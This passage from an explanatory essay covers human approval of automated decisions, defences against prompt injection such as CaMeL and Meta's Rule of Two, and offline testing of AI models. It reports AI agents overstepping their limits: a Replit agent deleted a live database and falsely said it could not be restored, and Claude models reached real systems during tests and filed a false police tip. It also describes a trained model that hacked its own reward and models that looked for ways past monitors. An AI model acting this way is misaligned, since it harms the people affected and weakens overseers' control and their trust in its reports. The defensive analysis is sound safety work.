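Since July 2026, a state law has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That should prevent another 53-minute hold, but it gives cities no control over how much work they receive. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion, citing the San Francisco outage and warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. California Public Utilities Commission staff ruled in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that this was not a valid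 ground for protest. They approved the expansion in August, after asking Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" self-driving cars.

### Approving what an agent does

People who use AI agents also answer the agents' requests for confirmation. The requests rarely arrive all at once, but the same person has to answer them all day, so that person's attention limits how many they can handle.

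Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, long asked users for permission by default before changing files or running most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

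If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. How people respond to the dangerous commands matters more, and Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

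An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only six that the check had allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which might have made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

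A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts because the agent needs the user's approval only to reach files or servers outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

Fewer prompts should leave people less tired, but the experiment suggests this benefit is modest, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The sandbox's main benefit is that its limits hold whether or not anyone is reading the prompts. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues that safety depends on fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, and that prompts alone are not enough.

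In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Like Waymo, it had asked people to confirm a system's decisions, found that they couldn't reliably confirm so many, and gave most of them to software.

### When a person knows more

Handing a subtask to a person is worthwhile when the person has information or authority that the system lacks. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users know best whether a plan matches what they want, but software can often judge better than they can whether the line of code in a permission prompt is safe. Some of the rejected plans were probably harmless and just not to the user's taste, but the difference in rejection rates suggests that people do read plans.

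The automated check has trouble with the same kind of question. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The test set somewhat favours people over the check, because many of the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. But software can't always infer what someone meant from a vague request, and in those cases it has to ask.

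The authority of whoever takes over the work matters when other people will bear the consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In medicine, a radiologist who reads the X-rays that software leaves unreported is both trained and legally responsible.

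The work also has to be able to wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds. People can take over when they have several minutes to work out what is happening. A draft email can wait until the afternoon without harming anyone, but a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic immediately.

People can sometimes give the system information in advance. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software, so that cars would stay away from emergency scenes. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to this. One notice could redirect every car in the city, instead of hundreds of cars sending questions to a few dozen people.

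## Agent designs that take decisions away from the model

Prompt injection is the clearest case for taking decisions away from an AI agent, because no training method reliably prevents it and people miss most of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve. A designer can easily block an email agent from sending any messages, but many users want an agent that sends mail. For those users, the designer has to choose which decisions the model may still make after it reads a stranger's text.

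### Why training is not enough

Web developers had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They largely solved it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no such fix because they only predict what text comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give their instructions priority or by marking a stranger's text as data. However, Simon Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes an October 2025 study in which published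 defences, including trained ones, failed under determined testing. Even so, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were still saying that prompt injection could be fixed, according to mbgsec's security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

David C advises developers to judge an agent's tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. The guidance also includes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails an office can't read the staff's mail or send messages in their names, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

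In May 2026 ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, issued joint guidance with the NCSC and four agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want designers to set explicit limits on the steps an agent can plan, and to decide when a person must approve an action rather than letting the agent decide. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed at all, since ending it may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

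The NCSC followed this in August 2026 with interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre told organisations to work out how much autonomy a system needs, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. The technology news site DIGIT mentions "deterministic provers" among the possible extra safeguards. These are presumably programs that check an action against fixed rules before allowing it.

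An agent that reads a whole mailbox has access to sensitive information, which makes it risky. Companies sell such agents anyway, so researchers have looked for designs that keep them useful while limiting what hostile text can make them do.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a damaging action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns rules out some kinds of task.

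In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an item on a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. The model never receives the action's output, so hostile text in an order record can't reach it. But this means it can't use the output to decide what to do next. Such an agent can't summarise a document or handle a request its designers didn't foresee.

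The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model choose its own actions, but only before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model plans two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to Doe's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can still alter the text of the email. Because the model can't change its plan after reading untrusted content, it also can't handle requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". A fixed list of innocent-looking commands can still be dangerous, because an agent whose plan is only to find and move files could move confidential ones to a public network drive.

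For large sets of documents, the researchers describe a map-reduce pattern. A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Malicious instructions in one file can cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but they can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This is because the models that read the documents don't choose the agent's next step, and the step that combines their answers receives only those answers. An agent built this way can't explain how two contracts differ, because that would take more than a yes or no about each.

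Willison's dual LLM pattern, from 2023, is more flexible. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results as variables, which the privileged model refers to by name. For example, if the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, the software stores it as VAR, and the privileged model can tell the software to send an email to VAR without seeing the address. The privileged model therefore can't make decisions that require reading the text. It could not read a customer's complaint and work out an unusual remedy, for instance, although it could act on a yes-or-no answer about whether the customer wants a refund.

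The code-then-execute pattern goes further by having the model write a complete program for the job before any of it runs. The program can call tools or pass text to quarantined models. Because it can contain loops and conditions, it can handle tasks that a fixed list of steps can't, such as notifying everyone the user regularly works with, however many people that is. But the model can't rewrite the program halfway through, so the pattern suits routine jobs better than investigations, where the next question depends on the last answer.

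Context minimisation defends against manipulative instructions in the user's own message. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply. The model can no longer respond to the customer's wording, so it may also miss a harmless request to keep the answer short.

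Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tried the patterns on ten applications, including an assistant for email and calendars. They think a fixed plan would limit the assistant's users little, because the user's instruction usually determines the steps and incoming mail shouldn't. The contents of the messages the assistant writes are harder to protect. When the user replies to an attacker, hidden instructions in the attacker's email could make the assistant search for confidential information and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters, which even a careful user might not notice. A quarantined model could also encode the information in a draft if it had access to it.

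Requiring approval only for emails sent outside the company would stop confidential information from leaving it, but an attacker could still make the assistant ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. The coworker would have good reason to trust the message because it came from a colleague's account.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich addressed part of this problem in 2025 with CaMeL, a version of code-then-execute that keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It works in four steps:

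1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted text.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, a model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels data by origin. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy and blocks any call that breaks the policy.

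Suppose a user wants to send next year's budget to an accountant whose address is in a recent email, and an attacker has sent a message claiming to give the accountant's new address. In the plain dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model may put the attacker's address into VAR, and the privileged model will send the budget there without detecting the substitution. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an outside email, and a policy can forbid the agent from sending private files to such an address.

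*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an attacker can still get sensitive data out in a plausible email. CaMeL instead checks each tool call against a policy, and this check doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack. CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so developers can use it without retraining the model.

Someone has to write the policies, however, and a strict policy would also block the accountant's genuine new address until the user confirmed it. The user would still get approval prompts, but only when private data was about to go to an address from an untrusted source.

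*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python, in which an error in one step can change which step runs next. Hostile text that causes an error might therefore influence the order of actions, even though it can't add new ones. Other features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions, which would restrict the planning model further.

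CaMeL's labels record where data came from but not whether it is true. If the policy allows the agent to email calendar entries to the user's boss, an attacker who controls an entry can still put false information in the email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test, which they can apply before they build anything. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

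- **A:** it can process untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison welcomed Meta's addition of "changing state" to the third property, because an attacker who controls an agent can also use it to delete or alter things.

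Meta's own example is much like OWASP's, with a spam message that makes an email agent forward private mail to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so dropping any one of them prevents it:

| Property dropped | What the agent can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Search trusted senders' mail, and write and send replies by itself | Help with mail from strangers |
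| Private data | Read strangers' messages and reply to them from public information | Answers that draw on the user's own mail |
| Changing things or communicating outside | Read and summarise all mail, and draft replies | Sending to new people without a check |

The version without untrusted input is hard to build because an existing inbox is full of strangers' messages. When the agent searches the inbox, it has to skip those messages and anything hostile that a trusted friend has forwarded. For the version without private data, Meta suggests running the agent in a test environment. An agent that answers email sent to a company's public enquiries address would be more useful, provided it couldn't open customer records.

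Meta's third version can still send new mail to trusted recipients, or to anyone once a person has checked the draft. Neither exception is very secure, because an attacker may want to reach a coworker and people overlook dangerous requests. Removing all the sending tools would be safer, but the designer would also have to look for less obvious ways for data to leave. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention chatbots whose replies can include web images. An attacker can get the model to put private data into an image's web address, and loading the image on the user's screen then sends that data out.

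An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data. Software then cuts off its outside communication and gives it access to internal systems. The swap can go only one way, because whatever the agent read on the web stays in its context and might affect it later.

Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but soon added an objection to *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram marked an agent as "safe" if it could read untrusted text and change things but had no private data. Willison pointed out that such an agent can still do harm. The agent at the public enquiries address, for example, could send fraudulent offers to everyone who wrote in. An exception for this pair of properties would fix the problem but complicate the rule. Meta's researchers accepted the criticism,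 changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum standard.

The NCSC's guidance is stricter than Meta's rule. It gives an agent that has read a stranger's email only the stranger's privileges, so the agent should lose access to both the private inbox and the tools for sending mail as the user. Meta's rule lets the agent keep one or the other. Taken literally, the NCSC's version would prohibit even a read-only assistant that summarises strangers' messages alongside private ones, and such summaries are one of the main things people want from an email agent. Meta's rule seems a better starting point for that product, because a distorted summary usually does less harm than the theft of private email.

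Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes or unnecessary privileges, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects demand for agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person is impractical. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise these agents. Such supervision would give the decision back to a model, which hostile text might also mislead.

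### Fixed rules for agents with one job

Meta's rule has to suit every kind of agent, so it can't be very specific. A developer whose agent does only one job can write much more detailed rules and have ordinary program code enforce them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails. Its example is an airline agent that can cancel a flight the customer has already taken, because the rule against doing so appears only in the model's instructions. If the cancellation tool checks the flight's status itself, the agent can still request a cancellation but no longer decides whether the rules allow it.

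The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety and security of agents. In 61% of them the designers gave the agent no safety rules, and in another 24% they gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Code can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. The five benchmarks with precise rules for an agent's whole job all tested agents with a narrow purpose, probably because a developer can list in advance what such an agent might do.

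The researchers then worked out which rules they could enforce with code. They took rules for an airline's customer service agent and an in-car voice assistant from existing benchmarks. The benchmark for a medical records assistant had no rules, so they generated some with language models.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
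| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. More complicated methods that track the flow of information, as CaMeL does, were seldom necessary. The medical figure is the least reliable, because hospital staff might have written quite different rules.

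The other 33 requirements included rules about tone, invented facts and the order in which to ask questions. Some depended on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. A developer could instead use a cruder rule that code can enforce, such as blocking compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but this would also block it for a customer who asks for "some money back".

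Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without guardrails. The model received the full written rules either way, so the guardrails were the main difference. "Violations" in the table are the share of runs without guardrails in which the agent broke at least one enforceable rule.

| Agent and model | Violations without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
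|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, there were no violations of these rules, because the code rejected every tool call that broke one. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, which is more informative because developers often worry that restrictions will make an agent less useful. The improvements were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so its gains of six tasks for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5 could easily be chance.

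The researchers suggest that the agents did better because the guardrail's error messages identify the rule they broke. An agent that gets an error message can try something else, whereas one that wrongly cancels a ticket may finish as if it had succeeded. Newer models probably break fewer rules and so benefit less from guardrails, as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests. But a company that can't accept even one wrong cancellation would still want the check.

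The medical test also compared general tools with narrower ones. In one version, GPT-5 had two general tools that could send any request to the records system. In another, it had eight specific tools, one for each kind of request. Neither version had guardrails. With the specific tools, violations fell from 39% to 23%, but completed tasks also fell, from 64% to 59%. When simulated users deliberately tried to manipulate the agent, the specific tools reduced violations from 78% to 62%. Most of the protection came from adding rules on how the agent could use the specific tools.

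A fixed rule can also depend on information that the model provides. The airline guardrail checks who owns a ticket by comparing the owner with a customer ID that the agent enters. A customer who persuaded the agent to enter the owner's ID would pass this check unless something else tied the ID to the customer's login. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest blocking a similar chatbot from accessing other customers' data for the whole session, so that the model has no ID to choose.

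### Actions that are permitted but wrong

All these designs depend on someone deciding in advance what the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example in which every check passes and the result is still wrong. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company allows payments to this vendor and of this size, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

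This case has no attacker, and the Rule of Two wouldn't help if the agent read only trusted documents. CaMeL's labels wouldn't help either, because the data comes from legitimate sources. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. This would work for subscriptions, but only if someone had anticipated them. But an agent that may pay only approved invoices could still pay one that a supplier had inflated and a manager had approved without checking.

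A user's own request can also cause harm. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to company computers. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which investigators might have needed, because its permissions allow it. Plan-then-execute would not prevent this, because the model bases its plan on the request, which already includes the harmful step. The company would have to remove the agent's ability to delete logs, or have the software check whether the employee is allowed to request the deletion.

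Even an agent that can only read and summarise mail can contribute to a harmful action. If a hostile email leads it to report that a supplier has changed bank accounts, the user may send the next payment to the attacker.

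## What AI companies have removed from products and tests

AI companies have seldom removed a whole ability from an agent they sell. More often, they have blocked certain data, websites or requests. In 2026 they made a much larger cut inside their own laboratories by removing live internet access from models in tests and training.

### Memory and money in ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which uses a web browser and other tools to do things like compare hotels or fill in an order. OpenAI launched it without ChatGPT's existing memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, because it worried that a hostile web page could use prompt injection to extract those details.

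An agent with no stored memories can't leak them, even if an attack succeeds. The drawback is that users have to repeat preferences that ordinary ChatGPT would remember. Removing memory also gave only limited protection, because the agent could still open websites where the user had logged in, such as email, which usually contains more private information than a chatbot's memory.

OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some high-risk financial tasks, such as bank transfers. This didn't remove the tasks, since the browser could still load a bank's website. To remove transfers, OpenAI would have had to block the agent from banking sites, which would also have prevented it from checking a user's balance.

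### Blocked sites in Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic accepted that drawback a month later when it tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude click and type in the user's browser, with 1,000 subscribers. It blocked the agent from categories of website including financial services, adult content and pirated material. The block applies however the model interprets a request, but someone has to put each site in the right category, and the agent can still reach many sites that take card payments.

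Before the launch, Anthropic ran 123 prompt injection tests covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of attacks that only work in browsers, such as instructions hidden in invisible form fields, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

These figures cover the safeguards together, so they don't isolate the effect of blocking sites. They also don't measure how much blocking banks limits what a hijacked agent can do, because a success rate counts an attack that makes the agent delete mail the same as one that makes it empty a bank account.

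Simon Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern, called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely. Anthropic defended the pilot by saying that internal tests can't reproduce the full variety of how people browse, so it needed real users to learn which attacks to expect. In November 2025 it reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said this was still a meaningful risk. A pilot with 1,000 volunteers is a reasonable way to learn, but one successful attack in nine is far too many for an agent with access to someone's email.

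### Sending requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, sends some requests to a weaker model. This is substitution in the hierarchy of controls, because the user still gets an answer, but from a model that should be less able to help with something dangerous.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into categories. They check the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's generally released models in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development. If a disguised request gets past the classifier, the strong model answers it.

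The classifier will also divert harmless requests to the weaker model. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier diverts 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it diverts 950 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the diverted requests are harmless. This is the best argument for routing instead of refusing, because a student who asks how a computer virus spreads gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

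Anthropic gives some partners Claude Mythos 5, which runs without the cyber safeguards. The company also reduces the safeguards for organisations that test its models, because their tests would otherwise measure the classifier instead of the model's hacking ability. In late October, the safeguards were still part of general release models like Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

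### Boundaries that existed only in words

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also wrongly told him that there was no way to restore the data.

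Lemkin complained that Replit gave its customers no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and production databases. An application's real users depend on the production database, and the development database is a copy for trying things out. Once the two are separate, an agent that wipes the database it is working on destroys only the copy.

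The agent can still delete a database, but it has no access to the production database. This is less convenient for programmers, since a fault caused by one odd customer record may never show up in the copy of the database. Changes also have to reach the live system eventually, where a bad one can still do damage. A customer can undo the protection entirely by giving the agent a login to the production database.

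Some of Anthropic's tests had a similar flaw. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The same outside partner built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

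Unlike Lemkin's agent, which broke an instruction, Claude had been told falsely that it had no internet access. In its August post, Anthropic suggests that this statement may have contributed, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real. In one case the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone has set up the network wrongly.

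Anthropic blames both the configuration and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, meaning the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real. The other is recklessness, since they were willing to do harm on the real internet to solve a test.

Anthropic took a long time to find out that the tests weren't offline. It first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, without finding anything else as serious. A developer that believes it has removed something should therefore test that it is gone, and Anthropic now wants testers to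 verify the network settings before every evaluation.

### Cutting off the live internet

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on during a capture-the-flag exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring of each run and tighter controls on internet access.

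Anthropic went further in two steps. At the end of August it made "no internet access" the default for cyber tests by its outside partners and adopted the same rule internally. The only outside connection should be to the model itself. Then in October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described misbehaviour on real websites:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
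- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The sensitive form was presumably the one used in the most notorious case, in which Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

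Anthropic responded by cutting internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had already done this for some of the riskiest cyber tests, and that the wider cut will last until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring can stop this kind of behaviour. The order is awkward for the company because it first disconnected the cyber tests, which looked dangerous, but the incident involved filling in a web form, an ordinary office task.

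OpenAI made the equivalent change to training. On 20 September 2026, one of its unreleased models got online through a badly configured server during a training run. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, then cut live web access from all training of its most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. This substitute keeps much of the live web's usefulness, because a model can learn to look things up in a copy.

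OpenAI says it will keep its rule against internet access during training until better safeguards exist, because alignment research, monitoring and internet security are not yet good enough to relax it. The rule was still in force in November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Software can send many requests in that time, so the halt limits the damage from an escape but doesn't replace the disconnection.

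The tests aren't fully disconnected, Constantin notes, because OpenAI needs some outside links to run and watch them. OpenAI had its strongest models look for ways out. They found real flaws, but no easy way out that the monitors would miss. The company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

Customers' models still use the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* defends treating models in development differently by pointing out that they may not have finished their safety training. This reason is sound but incomplete. Tests of hacking ability also reward a model for persistence and for finding ways around obstacles, and developers run them thousands of times, so even a rare failure will eventually happen.

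The pauses delayed Anthropic's work. The company briefly stopped its internal cyber tests, stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and halted its riskier training tasks for several weeks. At the end of August, some of those tasks were still waiting for a manual review. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it began doing so in April, before the incidents became known, so cutting internet access explains little of that move.

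### What offline tests can't measure

AISI had good reason to leave the internet on, since real attackers have it and the institute wanted to know what a model could do with an attacker's tools. A model without internet access can't download a program published that morning, rent a server or trick an employee into revealing a password, so its score tends to underestimate what it could do for a criminal. A stored copy of the web closes part of the gap by letting the model read whatever was online when the copy was made, but the model still can't get a reply from anyone.

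Offline tests also reveal less about how a model behaves. Anthropic learned that Claude would submit a police tip form it shouldn't have because Claude had access to the real form. In a stored copy, a form does nothing unless a designer has anticipated its use and built something behind it, and few people would have anticipated a model using a police tip line.

Developers can simulate the missing parts, but then they need to know whether the model treats the simulation as real. A model that attacks a simulated company may be reckless, or it may have correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's four incidents the systems were real, and the company has not settled how far the models had realised this.

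Anthropic's new classifier flags a model that probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the model's action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers can still count attempts to escape the test environment, but a blocked attempt doesn't show what the model would have done outside, which was the important part of AISI's exercise.

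Disconnecting a test from the internet can provoke the behaviour that disconnecting it is supposed to prevent. If the test was written for the live web, some of its tasks will become impossible. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for another way to finish. Many of the unintended actions in its October report came from ambiguous or impossible tasks. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it.

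Some tests may still need the internet. Anthropic and the outside tester decide on these case by case, based on whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model exceeds its task. That condition seems right, but it makes the test depend on a monitor again, and the companies took tests offline because they didn't trust their monitors enough.

### Taking bad tasks out of training

Cutting internet access lowers exposure but doesn't change the model's habits. Anthropic has also removed a possible cause of those habits. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If a task contains a loophole, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

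In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and reviewed the tasks. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for loopholes, errors or misconfiguration, and allowed them back into training only after someone had fixed them.

To see what such tasks do, its researchers trained a model on 80 real ones that were open to cheating. They then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems outside. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

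The comparison with an earlier version of the model is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because the training used only flawed tasks and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic claims only that its failure to remove every flawed task was partly responsible for the incidents. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Still, removing flawed tasks from training is the only removal described here that could make a model safer after release, when it has access to the live internet again.

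### Who can undo a removal

| Change | What enforces it | Who can reverse it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent without memory | The feature is missing | OpenAI | The agent doesn't recall earlier chats |
| Blocked sites in Claude for Chrome | A filter on site categories | Anthropic | The agent won't work on a blocked site |
| Fable 5's use of a weaker model | A classifier | Anthropic | Individual answers, but not the classifier's rules |
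| Replit's separate databases | Separate access to live data | Replit, or a customer who shares a live login | The customer can check what the agent can reach |
| Anthropic's offline evaluations | Network isolation and monitoring | Anthropic | What the company publishes |
| OpenAI's offline training | Network isolation and monitoring | OpenAI | What the company publishes |

Users can't reverse most of these changes, so they can't switch them off out of fatigue, as people do with approval prompts. Replit's separation is the only one that customers can bypass. This is hard to avoid, because the database belongs to the customer, who may have a legitimate reason to let an agent repair it.

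Changes to products are easy to notice. If Anthropic let its browser agent into banking sites, customers would find out within hours and security researchers would start testing it. But nobody outside OpenAI would notice if it reconnected a training run to the internet. Both companies have said they will restore access when their safeguards are good enough, and each will decide for itself when that is. Anthropic planned to have METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, review its summer incidents. A regular outside check of the network settings would be more useful for detecting restored access, since those settings were what failed.

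Reversal can also happen by accident, as it did in the tests that Anthropic's partner misconfigured. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the new ones.

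## Robotaxi subtasks that were removed and later restored

A company that can restore a removed subtask whenever it likes has to decide when the system is ready. Waymo restored freeway driving twice in 2026, and each time its cars later drove into closed lanes again. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, the company declined and relied on software updates instead.

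### Six months of freeway rides

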